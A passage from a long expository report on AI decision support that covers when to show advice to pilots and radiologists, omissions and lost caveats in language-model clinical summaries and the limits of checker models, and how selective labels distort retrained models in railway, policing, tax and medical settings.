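Recommendations did not make pilots faster than continuous support did. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three kinds of AI support decided about 85 to 120 seconds sooner than those with the table alone. During the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca for an urgent landing, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while pilots who saw only the recommendation had to check it before deciding.

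This preparation was less useful in the other two scenarios. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine before they chose an airport, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reorient themselves. Before the closure, they had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. They then needed a convenient airport near Hamburg, and had plenty of time to find one.

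Some pilots wanted recommendations only after they had reached their own decision. One compared this to working with a first officer, who is likely to agree instead of giving an independent opinion if the captain announces his preferred airport first.

### The time each option takes

Reading a scan without software before seeing its advice adds time, though estimates of how much are very uncertain. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of radiologists who searched chest CT scans for lung nodules. Compared with reading without software, each scan took 78 seconds longer when the software's marks appeared after a first reading and 11 seconds less when they appeared immediately. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the estimates came from only three and two studies, respectively. If the 78-second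 estimate is right, a hospital that reads 200 such scans a day would need more than four extra hours of radiologists' time daily.

The effect on reading time also varies between and within tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI help cut the average reading time for brain scans from 179 seconds to 136. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, two radiologists doing a similar task slowed down, one from 107 seconds to 122 and the other from 89 to 103. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* found that six radiologists saved 8 seconds per liver scan when they had to report every abnormality, but only about 1 second when they reported only suspected spread of bowel cancer. A department would therefore have to time its own readers before choosing.

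### Matching the timing to the task

Advice has to appear at once when the operator must decide quickly. A Patriot crew with a minute to identify an aircraft doesn't have time to form an independent judgement, reveal the software's answer and then reconsider. Designers have to find other ways to keep the crew from relying too much on that answer, such as showing how uncertain the classification is.

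For screening, where cancers are rare and a few extra seconds do no harm, the German alert looks like the best choice so far. Readers first judge the images without marks, very few cases need extra work, and the alert has found cancers in real clinics. Delayed marks on every image are harder to justify for experienced readers because of the time they take, but they make more sense for trainees, who need practice at searching. Singh and colleagues warn that people who always see marks from the start may lose, or never learn, the ability to find nodules without them.

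Advice on request suits an expert who has already found something and wants a second opinion. It is a poor safeguard against oversights, so a hospital that needs such a safeguard should not make the advice optional. Continuous support is better for work that develops over hours towards foreseeable decisions, as on a long flight or a hospital ward. Gaze-triggered cues could help in control rooms where engineers can list most of the dangerous events in advance, if the eye tracker works reliably. In the command-centre experiment, the researchers could not calibrate the eye tracker properly for 2 of the 25 students.

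## Summaries written by language models

Rankings, cut-offs and marks affect which scans or warnings an operator reads, but they leave the scans and warnings themselves unchanged. When a language model, an AI system that generates text, writes a summary, the operator reads a new document instead. The model selects the facts, orders them and chooses the words in one step. If it leaves out a detail, nothing on the screen shows that the detail existed. A security analyst can see that her list stops at event 100, but a doctor who reads five fluent sentences about a patient can't tell from them whether something important is missing.

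Hospitals increasingly use these summaries because patients' records are long. The hospital stays studied in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) had about 580 sentences of notes each. The paper lists summary tools at Stanford, at Penn Medicine and in Epic's hospital record system.

### From the record to the summary

A summary can lose a fact at several stages, beginning with the choice of documents that the model reads. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors tried Epic's tool on recent patients' records in 2024. The tool drew on discharge summaries and doctors' notes, so its summaries could not include a fact that only a nurse had written down. It also ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could process only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. One doctor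 complained that a summary covered just two notes. GPT-5.1 can process 400,000 tokens, so this limit matters much less now.

The model then selects facts from the documents it has read. In one case, a note mentioned that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant, but the summary left this out. Epic's tool gave the model the same instructions in every department, although emergency doctors and family doctors need different facts.

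A fact near the end of a long summary may get less attention, like an item low in a list. Changing one word can do more damage, as when a summary listed a patient's narrowed valve as moderate after a heart specialist had described it as "severe".

A doctor can catch these errors only by opening the original notes. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research study in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on links in their search results. Opening every note would also take up most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

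### Omission rate and severity

The simplest measure of this problem is the omission rate:

Omission rate = relevant facts left out ÷ relevant facts in the record

Researchers disagree about which facts are relevant. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) counts a missing fact as an omission only if it was necessary for safe and effective care, while other studies count many more missing facts.

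If a patient's record contains 40 relevant facts and the summary includes 39 of them, the omission rate is 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%, regardless of which fact is missing. Leaving out that the patient's knee ached last spring probably makes no difference to the doctor, but leaving out his penicillin allergy may lead her to prescribe a drug that could kill him.

A weighted rate would separate the two cases. If the allergy has a weight of 100 and each of the other 39 facts has a weight of 1, the total is 139:

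| What the summary leaves out | Omission rate | Weighted omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| One trivial fact | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Four trivial facts | 10% | 2.9% |
| The allergy | 2.5% | 72% |

A hospital that compared products by their unweighted omission rates would prefer one that lost the allergy to one that lost four trivial facts. But the weight of 100 is a judgement, and doctors might take months to agree on it. It is easier to report separately how often a model omits the kinds of fact that are most dangerous to lose. Among 200 patients with a drug allergy, a model that drops one of each patient's 40 facts at random will lose about five allergies. A model that is especially prone to dropping allergies could lose all 200 with the same omission rate of 2.5%.

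Few researchers have looked at severity in this way. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review in which only one of 30 such studies analysed the risks to patients.

### Omissions in clinical summaries

One of the studies that did grade severity was *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*). The team had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups, most of which varied the instructions. Fifty doctors took part in the review. Two of them compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

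The notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The doctors classed 286 of these omissions (16.7%) as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The 3.45% looks small partly because the total includes every spoken sentence, relevant or not. The model made about four omissions per note, including nearly two major ones for every three notes.

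Asgari and colleagues report that 44% of invented statements were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions still outnumbered major inventions by 286 to 84. The researchers were testing instructions from their own product, and they used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

Newer models still leave things out. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays and used software to identify ten possible omissions for each summary. Two board-certified doctors independently reviewed these possible omissions. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both doctors confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission, and they agreed on an average of 2.8 per summary. The study included no decoys, such as facts the summary already covered, so we don't know how readily the doctors would have accepted a wrong suggestion.

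How much a model leaves out also depends on how far it has to shorten the text. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with summaries by Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. GPT-5 labelled a source sentence as an omission if it was important and the summary did not cover it.

| Material | Average sentences in the source | Source length ÷ summary length | Share of source sentences labelled as omissions |
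|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 1.6 | 9% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 52 | 1.8 | 11% |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 115 | 6.7 | 49% |
| Notes for a discharge summary | 359 | 10.0 | 61% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 12.9 | 44% |

A summary one-tenth as long as the record has to leave out most of it. Hospital notes contain a lot of repetition, so the 61% does not mean that 61% of distinct facts were missing. It does suggest that a very short summary can't include everything a careful reader would call important, so a hospital that asks for five sentences will get omissions from any model.

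Some omissions are harmless. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) covered 100 emergency visits. GPT-4's summaries left out something clinically relevant 47% of the time, but individual errors had a low average potential for harm. Human-written notes also have omissions. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of four per note.

### Commercial products and dropped caveats

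In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft a note from the conversation between doctor and patient. They ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products in June and August 2026 and collected 565 notes. They used one AI model to propose possible errors, two models from different companies to try to refute each one, and another to settle disagreements between those two. By this method, 15.4% of the notes contained an omission.

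The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication lists. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the scribe recorded a prescription and nothing about allergies.

The 15.4% depends on how strict the reviewing models were. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction with a lenient one for a sample of notes, the share of proposed errors that passed review rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. One clinician upheld 20 of 21 errors, and another, working on a separate sample, upheld 12 of 12. But they also upheld all 13 of the rejected errors the researchers had mixed in. Either the strict review rejected real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when somebody suggests that a note is wrong.

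The audit also found notes that kept a fact but lost its caveat. A doctor warned a patient that sudden weight gain would need urgent attention, and the scribe put this warning in the instructions for booking a routine appointment. Another patient still had to arrange a heart tracing, but the note recorded it as done that day. A third had a choice of two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescriptions. These errors are easy to overlook in a count of missing facts, because the tracing and the antibiotics appear in the notes. They can also be worse than omissions, because a doctor who might otherwise have ordered a heart tracing probably won't after reading that it was done.

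An intelligence summary could lose a caveat in the same way, if "possibly a missile launcher" became "a missile launcher". But the rates above come from medicine and may not apply to intelligence, incident or security reports. *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) examined a related problem in 240 model responses to prompts that included maritime and military scenarios, such as whether to engage an approaching ship. On five-point scales, people rated the responses fairly high for plausibility and for suggesting clear actions, but gave them an average of only 2.4 for showing their assumptions, sources or reasoning. The raters often disagreed on that scale. The study did not measure omissions, but it suggests that a commander may find a response convincing without being able to see what it is based on.

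### Reading the summary before the source

An omission matters more if the summary shapes readers' views before they see anything else. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published an experiment on the placement of Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. The participants were 278 American consumers, not operators. Each imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend.

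Participants first read the seller's description of each product. Half then saw the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. After each stage, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers edited real summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, and paired them with positive or negative reviews, so the two sources agreed for some products and conflicted for others.

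The summary had much more influence when it came before the reviews. The researchers' statistical model implies that it moved participants' feelings about the product about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came first and 0.4 points when it came second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two sources conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews.

Negative summaries affected ratings more than positive ones, especially when placed first. They lowered the rating by about 1.5 points, while positive ones raised it by 0.3. If participants already liked the products after reading the sellers' descriptions, their ratings had less room to rise than to fall, which could explain part of the difference.

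Participants also underestimated the summaries' influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their ratings more. The reverse happened in only about 5% of cases. A person can be swayed by something she considers unhelpful, so these rankings are an imperfect measure of perceived influence. Still, the result is a reason to doubt operators who say they only glance at the summary and rely on the record.

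The effect on a doctor or commander could be larger or smaller than in this experiment. The participants had little at stake, but the experiment showed all of them the reviews, whereas a doctor in a hurry may never open the notes that would correct her first impression. The experiment varied the tone of the summaries, not what they left out, so it did not measure how often people who read the source afterwards find a fact the summary omitted.

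### Links from sentences to sources

Many products attach a link to each sentence of a summary. The links in ChatGPT and NotebookLM lead to the source but don't show readers which sentences are most likely to be wrong (*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, 2026). Links also often lead to a long document that a busy clinician has no time to search. A model could instead quote the exact words that support each claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that most models could attach a word-for-word quotation to more than 90% of their claims about clinical questions.

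Linking each sentence of a summary to a quotation from the patient's record would help a doctor notice that the model had changed a valve problem from severe to moderate. She could still miss an allergy that the model left out, because there would be no sentence to link to the record.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that showed which of a model's claims were unsupported and which of the source's claims the model had left out. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit AI-written text about scientific papers, and did a similar task with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less with the new display but did not change its text significantly more. The study measured how much text people changed, so it could have missed a few well-chosen corrections. Participants liked the idea of the display but found it cluttered, especially when they were short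 of time.

### Fields that the model must fill

A form with a box marked "allergies" makes some omissions visible, because a doctor can see when the box is empty. Experiments by Asgari and colleagues support this. In one comparison, they told the model to write "unknown" where the transcript gave no information, and always to state whether the patient had drug allergies. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. In another series of experiments, the model had to fill in a fixed structure, and major omissions fell from 61 to 0.

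Between the two versions in the second comparison, the researchers mainly changed instructions other than the fixed structure, telling the model, for example, to be highly detailed and to include everything important that the patient had denied. The fixed structure does not explain that second improvement, because the version with 61 major omissions already had one and already told the model to write "not mentioned" in any field without information. The researchers changed several instructions at once in both comparisons, so the separate effect of any one of them is unclear.

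A model can also put something false in a field. In the scribe audit, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies, and one product recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from somebody having a heart attack. If the hospital already has an allergy list, copying it into the field is safer than having a model write it. Fields also protect only the facts that somebody planned a field for.

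### Lists of possible omissions

Software can look for unforeseen omissions by comparing the whole record with the summary. Bedi and colleagues built a system that scores each sentence in the record for its importance and for whether the summary covers it, then highlights the sentences that seem important and missing.

Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of summaries, about half of them with software highlighting omissions. Without highlights, the clinicians found 50% of the omissions. With highlights, they found 60% themselves, a difference that could have been chance. The share that was either highlighted by the software or found by the clinicians was 79%, but this includes every highlighted omission, whether or not anybody acted on it. Reviews with highlights took no longer (about 11 minutes each). When software checked the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with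 and without highlights.

Highlighting also saves doctors little reading when records are long. To leave no more than 15% of omissions unhighlighted on average, the system had to highlight 62% to 72% of the source sentences in the three kinds of material that needed the most shortening. For a 359-sentence record, that came to about 236 sentences.

Lin and colleagues kept the list to ten sentences. Their software learned from past hospital stays which sentences doctors tend to include in their own summaries, then looked for similar sentences missing from the AI summary. Both doctors confirmed 28% of its suggestions, and at least one doctor confirmed 56%. Each check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. The researchers could not measure how many omissions the software missed, since the doctors would have had to read every record in full. Software trained on doctors' habits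 may also miss what doctors usually leave out.

### A second model as a checker

Many companies have a second model read the source and the summary and report any problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well this works for omissions. They made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a correct note and a flawed copy. The copy was missing a fact in 298 pairs and had one added or altered in the other 202.

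Eight versions of the checker gave the flawed copy of a note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission, where chance would give 50%. Omissions are harder to catch because they leave no sentence in the note to compare with the transcript. Rewording the instructions and asking the checker several times didn't solve the problem.

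The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both performed poorly when the note left out the main statement of a fact but still mentioned it elsewhere. Listing facts first doesn't necessarily help a model write the note, though. When Asgari and colleagues tried it with GPT-4, major omissions rose from 24 to 47.

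Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 notes and 154 of them contain an omission, which is the 15.4% rate from the scribe audit. The second version would correctly flag about 57 of those notes, miss the other 97, and wrongly flag about 52 notes without omissions. These figures are only a rough guide, because the flagging thresholds did not carry over to notes from real products. A model from another company also did better with one of the original sets of instructions, so newer checkers may find more omissions.

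As with unflagged scans, doctors may check a note less carefully once a checker has passed it, and so never open the record that contains the fact it left out.

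## How unseen cases distort later models and habits

When software hides a kind of case, it can also make the next version of the software worse at finding that kind. Operators examine only the cases they are shown, and only examined cases get a confirmed label, such as "intruder" or "harmless". Engineers use those labels to train the next model and to measure how well it works. If the first model gave one kind of critical item low scores, the next model has few examples to learn from, and the test data contain too few to reveal the problem, which can last for years without anyone intending it.

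### Two rounds of inspections

Suppose a railway's sensors produce 1,200 warnings a month, 200 about wheel bearings and 1,000 about axles. Each group includes 100 real faults. The software flags every bearing warning and no axle warning, because engineers trained it on old records that were mostly about bearings. Inspectors can check 100 warnings a month. They randomly choose 90 bearing warnings and 10 axle warnings, and they recognise every fault they see.

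In the first month, inspections find 45 worn bearings and one cracked axle. A model trained on these raw counts would estimate that bearing faults are 45 times as common as axle faults. If the railway divides the next month's inspections in that proportion, only two go to axles, and there is an 81% chance that neither finds a crack.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of bearings and axles | 90 and 10 | 98 and 2 |
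| Faults found in bearings and axles | 45 and 1 | 49 and 0 |
| Measured sensitivity | 98% | 100% |
| True sensitivity | 50% | 50% |

Measured sensitivity is the share of confirmed faults that the software had flagged, 45 out of 46 in the first month. True sensitivity is the share of all faults that it flagged, 100 out of 200. The measured figure improves in the second month only because inspectors have almost stopped looking where the software misses faults.

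An engineer could avoid the worst of this by calculating the share of inspections that found a fault. The results, 50% for bearings and 10% for axles, are both correct, but ten axle inspections are far too few to train a model to recognize which axle warnings are real. A manager who wants to find as many faults as possible might also compare the two rates and stop inspecting axles, and then nobody would know if the axle rate later rose to 60%.

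### Outcomes that nobody observes

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether he would have returned for trial. Researchers can't simply infer this from released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have reacted to something the records leave out, such as the defendant's behavior in court.

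Selective labels make some models much easier to test than others. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a small lender. If a model is stricter than the loan officers, the lender can check whether the customers it would have refused defaulted, but if the model is more lenient, there are no repayment data for the extra customers it would approve. Similarly, if a new model picked 50 axle warnings that nobody had inspected, anywhere from 0 to 50 of them could be real.

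Lakkaraju and Kleinberg's team suggest a partial solution called contraction, which uses differences in how lenient judges are. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. The model then selects the riskiest of them for hypothetical jailing until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and researchers compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to return with the number for that judge. This works only if the judges see similar defendants, and it can't evaluate decisions about people whom even the lenient judge would jail. D'Amour describes a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that combines labels from two groups in a randomised trial. It narrows the range of possible results but can't give an exact figure for software that decides alone.

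Medical decisions can also prevent an outcome from being observed. If doctors withdraw life support because a patient seems unlikely to recover, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) handles such patients separately and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. The guesses are imperfect, but leaving these patients out would make the test unrepresentative.

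### Verification bias and its correction

In medicine, the distortion of measured sensitivity is called verification bias. Doctors order a biopsy for most patients with an abnormal scan but for few with a normal one, so most of the disease that the scan missed stays out of the data. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals, and an older review that found it, unnoticed by the researchers, in 26% of 145 studies.

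Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Let n₁ be the number of flagged cases and p₁ the share of checked flagged cases that prove critical. Let n₂ and p₂ be the same figures for unflagged cases. Then

Corrected sensitivity = n₁p₁ ÷ (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂)

For the railway's first month, this gives (200 × 0.5) ÷ (200 × 0.5 + 1,000 × 0.1), or 50%, which is the true figure. Cronin and Vickers use an example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008). Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those are ill. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 are ill. Sensitivity appears to be 50 out of 55, or 91%, but the corrected figure is 57%.

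The formula assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who have a biopsy are no more likely to be ill than those who don't. A doctor who feels a lump and orders a biopsy despite a normal scan breaks this assumption. The 40 patients would then be more likely to be ill than the other 360, and the correction would make the scan look worse than it is. When the assumption holds, the share of flagged patients who are ill needs no correction. In an example from Alonzo, that share is 47% both among all patients and among those doctors checked.

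The correction is also unreliable when checks of unflagged cases turn up very few misses. If doctors in the 500-patient example had found one ill patient with a normal scan instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have risen from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers found that a published cervical cancer study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after finding no misses, and a single miss would have reduced it to 70%. The estimate was much more stable in a study of heart scans with 32 known misses, where changing that number to 25 or 40 gave a sensitivity of 68% or 62%.

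The railway's ten axle inspections are too few. They have a 35% chance of finding no cracks, which would give a corrected sensitivity of 100%, and a 19% chance of finding two, which would give 33%. If inspectors check no axles, there is no p₂ and the formula can't be used.

### When feedback runs away

The most influential analysis of the loop, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), concerns software that uses crime records to recommend where police should patrol. It models the loop as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

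If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn model still does not settle on an even split of patrols. The long-run split depends on the starting balls and on luck, and if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If officers discover crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. If each colour starts with 100 balls and grows as it would on average, the quieter area still gets a third of the patrols when the other has about 200,000 balls. If the rates were 10% and 20%, its share would fall to a third when the other had only 400. Small differences between areas are therefore unlikely to cause a rapid runaway in this model, but large ones can. Software that discards old records may drift faster because it has less history to offset new records.

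The runaway result depends on three assumptions: the software sends officers where past counts are high, the counts come only from places officers visited, and nobody adjusts them for the number of visits. Random patrols would break the first assumption, and crimes reported by residents weaken the second. If residents' reports had half the weight, the paper's formula would give the quieter area 46.4% of patrols, close to the correct 47.6%. But this assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally reliably, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't.

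Ensign and colleagues remove the third assumption by discarding some discovered crimes before they reach the software. If 90% of patrols go to one area, they drop 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other area. They tested this in simulations based on crime records and estimated drug use in Oakland, California. The unadjusted urn model ended up sending every patrol to an area that should have received 56.7%, but with the adjustment, that area's share settled near the correct figure. The patrols and discoveries were simulated, so the study shows how the software could behave but not what happened in Oakland.

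*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on observed labels can make a model as wrong as its design allows, even if the population never changes. In the paper's example, nine in ten loan applicants belong to one group, the rest belong to another, and everyone would repay. The model is so simple that raising one group's score lowers the other's. Once it favours the small group, the lender sees only that group's repayments, and retraining pushes the scores as far apart as possible. With data on everybody, the two scores would have been equal. The example is extreme, and it doesn't show how often real models fail this way.

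### Fraud, tax and medical systems

A model can keep learning from new cases and still get the wrong answer, as Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) show with simulated insurance claims in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. They gave each claim two characteristics that made fraud more likely. An insurer that always investigated the most suspicious claim kept choosing claims with the highest possible value of both. After 1,000 investigations, it knew their combined effect but not how much each contributed. When the insurer instead chose claims at random, with more suspicious ones more likely to be picked, it learned both effects correctly.

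Results from real tax audits are more reassuring. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used data from random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for 2006 to 2014. Because the IRS had already audited every return in the data, the researchers could simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year and see what each would have found.

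| How the replay chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Error in estimated average underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| Mostly the highest, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

Always choosing the highest prediction found the most tax, so there was no damaging runaway feedback loop. Henderson and colleagues suggest that tax returns vary so much, and predictions are so imprecise, that even this method audited many different kinds of return. With a larger population, the returns with the highest predictions might not be varied enough. The replay also gave every method a good start by beginning with two years of random audits. Including a 10% random sample reduced the tax found by about 5%, a difference that could be chance, but made the estimate of underpayment much more accurate.

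The IRS trained its main score for selecting returns to audit on random audits, about 15,000 a year, and left out the results of its ordinary audits. This protects the score from the feedback loop, but the number of random audits has been falling. The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) says the IRS had also piloted an AI method of selecting audits without documenting key parts of it. The tax agency's watchdog, TIGTA (2025), recommended that the IRS measure whether its AI models work as expected and correct them when their performance drifts.

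Pinterest has a live system that uses deliberate checks to supply most of the labels that would otherwise be missing. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes software that scores images and text for low quality. Items above a threshold go to human reviewers, and the rest pass automatically, apart from a sample that people audit. The new version automatically passed 42% of the items it handled, up from 20%. The audits suggested that the share of low-quality items it missed had fallen slightly, to 13.2%. Without the audits, Pinterest would have had little idea whether the extra automatic passes were safe.

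Gao and colleagues also tested several ways of retraining the model on six months of stored data. One version was retrained on cases that earlier versions had got wrong, and another on a representative sample. When the lowest-scoring half of items passed automatically, the first version missed 72% of the low-quality items in the final month, compared with 16% for the second. The known errors used to retrain the first version came mostly from items that the system had selected for review. These results come from an offline test, not the live service.

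Medical studies that observe the whole loop, from a missed case to a worse model, are hard to find, but some hospitals' arrangements could produce such a loop. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a monitoring method in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the imaging software's output. If the software misses a nodule and a radiologist who relies on it overlooks the nodule too, she reports clear lungs, and the method counts the miss as agreement.

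Some developers now train clinical models on judgements by other AI models. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) found no prospective study that used clinical measures independent of the AI judge to compare this with training on clinicians' labels. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) simulated a loop in which medical models learned from AI-generated data. The data became more uniform and more reassuring, but the simulation was accelerated, so real records may change more slowly.

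### What operators stop expecting

Operators also learn from the cases they see. If the railway has ten inspectors and checks two axle warnings a month, each inspector will find a cracked axle about once every four years. People are more likely to miss faults that are this rare (the low-prevalence effect), and finding worn bearings every day may not keep an inspector alert to cracks.

An inspector could stop expecting cracks, get worse at recognising them, or both. The experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled suggest that expectation declines first, since rarity mainly changed how much evidence people wanted. But laboratory sessions are too short to show how years without practice affect skill.

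The other evidence on skill is indirect. The marking aid in Goh's baggage experiment seemed to improve people's own skill, but they had practised on the items it marked, whereas operators whose software hides a type of case get no practice on it. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had learned their job without risk scores, an advantage that newcomers lack if they learn mostly from cases that software selected. Studies that follow such operators for years are hard to find, so the size of this effect is unknown.

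Lost skill would also make the labels less accurate. Suppose the inspectors recognise only half of the cracked axles they examine. The other half enter the training data as harmless, and the share of axle inspections that find a fault falls from 10% to 5%. The corrected sensitivity is then 67% instead of 50%, so the formula understates the share of faults the system misses. A second inspector with the same habits might make the same mistake, but an ultrasonic test would not depend on what either inspector expected.

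### The price of random review

The most direct remedy is to review a random share of low-ranked cases. This supplies training examples that the old model would never have selected, and it also helps to estimate what the system misses. On average, each inspection that the railway moves from bearings to axles finds 0.1 cracked axles instead of 0.5 worn bearings.

| Random axle inspections a month | Worn bearings found | Cracked axles found | Total |
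|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 45 | 1 | 46 |
| 30 | 35 | 3 | 38 |

With ten random inspections, the railway therefore finds four fewer faults a month. The inspections are worthwhile immediately if missing a cracked axle does more than five times as much harm as missing a worn bearing. Otherwise, the benefit has to come from a better model. After a year, the railway would have labels for 120 axle warnings, about 12 of them real, and would have found 48 fewer faults. If those labels helped engineers build a model that raised the number of faults found each month from 50 to 60, the railway would make up the loss in about five months, but 12 real examples may well be too few to build such a model.

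When critical items are very rare, as among the hospital's unflagged scans, random review finds almost none of them. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) says that choosing all labels at random is impractical for any live fraud system. The insurance method is a compromise that favours suspicious cases but gives every case some chance of being checked. Some checks also burden people. An honest taxpayer has to put up with an audit, and a hospital can't biopsy healthy people at random, though it can ask a second radiologist to read their scans.

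### Weighting the labels

Once the railway has some labels from both groups, it can weight each label by 1 divided by its chance of inspection. A bearing warning had a 90 in 200 chance, so each of the 45 worn bearings counts as about 2.2. An axle warning had a 10 in 1,000 chance, so the one cracked axle counts as 100. Both weighted totals are about 100, so a model trained on the weighted labels would no longer treat bearing faults as 45 times as common as axle faults.

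A single label with a weight of 100 makes the result unstable, because finding one more crack would double the estimate. Gao and colleagues limit extreme weights, which reduces the instability but brings back some of the original bias. Weighting also requires the software to record each item's chance of inspection when it selects items. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two further conditions for exact estimates. Every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label, because if inspectors never check axles, there are no axle labels to weight. The recorded data must also account for any link between getting a label and the true answer.

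When random checks are impossible, engineers can account for missing labels during training. Valdrighi and colleagues assign each unlabelled case a range of possible probabilities and train the model against the worst-case values in that range. In simulated lending, the resulting model performed almost as well as one trained with every label. The method depends on choosing a good range, and a range of 0% to 100% gives the model little to learn from.

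### Outcomes that arrive anyway

Some labels arrive whether or not an operator examined the case. A cancer may be diagnosed between screenings, a customer may report a fraudulent payment, and a cracked axle may break. If 5% of cracked axles broke each month, the railway would discover five of them that way, compared with one from its ten random inspections. Those labels would come too late to prevent the damage, but they would still be useful.

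These outcomes are biased too, and the absence of a bad outcome is weak evidence that a case was harmless. Customers don't notice every fraud, and a sick patient who recovers after treatment may look like a false alarm. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that sensitivity and specificity can both look too high when flagged patients get a better confirming test than unflagged patients do. In one lung-scan study it describes, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the standard check, and the researchers judged the others by different criteria. The railway would make a similar mistake if it inspected flagged wagons but assumed that every other wagon was sound until it broke down.

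Engineers can learn from a broken axle only if they can connect it to the earlier warning that nobody checked. The railway therefore has to keep low-scored warnings, with their scores and the model version that produced them, for at least as long as a crack takes to become a break.

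## Testing operators and system together before deployment

A blind spot in the training data can stay hidden for years, so it is worth looking for before anybody relies on the software. Running the software alone on old cases shows how often it is right, but not whether a radiologist will find more bleeds with it than without it. In the nursing study, misleading predictions made people fail on cases they found easy unaided, which no test of the software alone could have revealed. A joint test measures how the operator and the system perform together, including cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong.

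### The steps of a joint test

Suppose the hospital is considering software that marks suspected bleeds on head scans. A joint test could go as follows:

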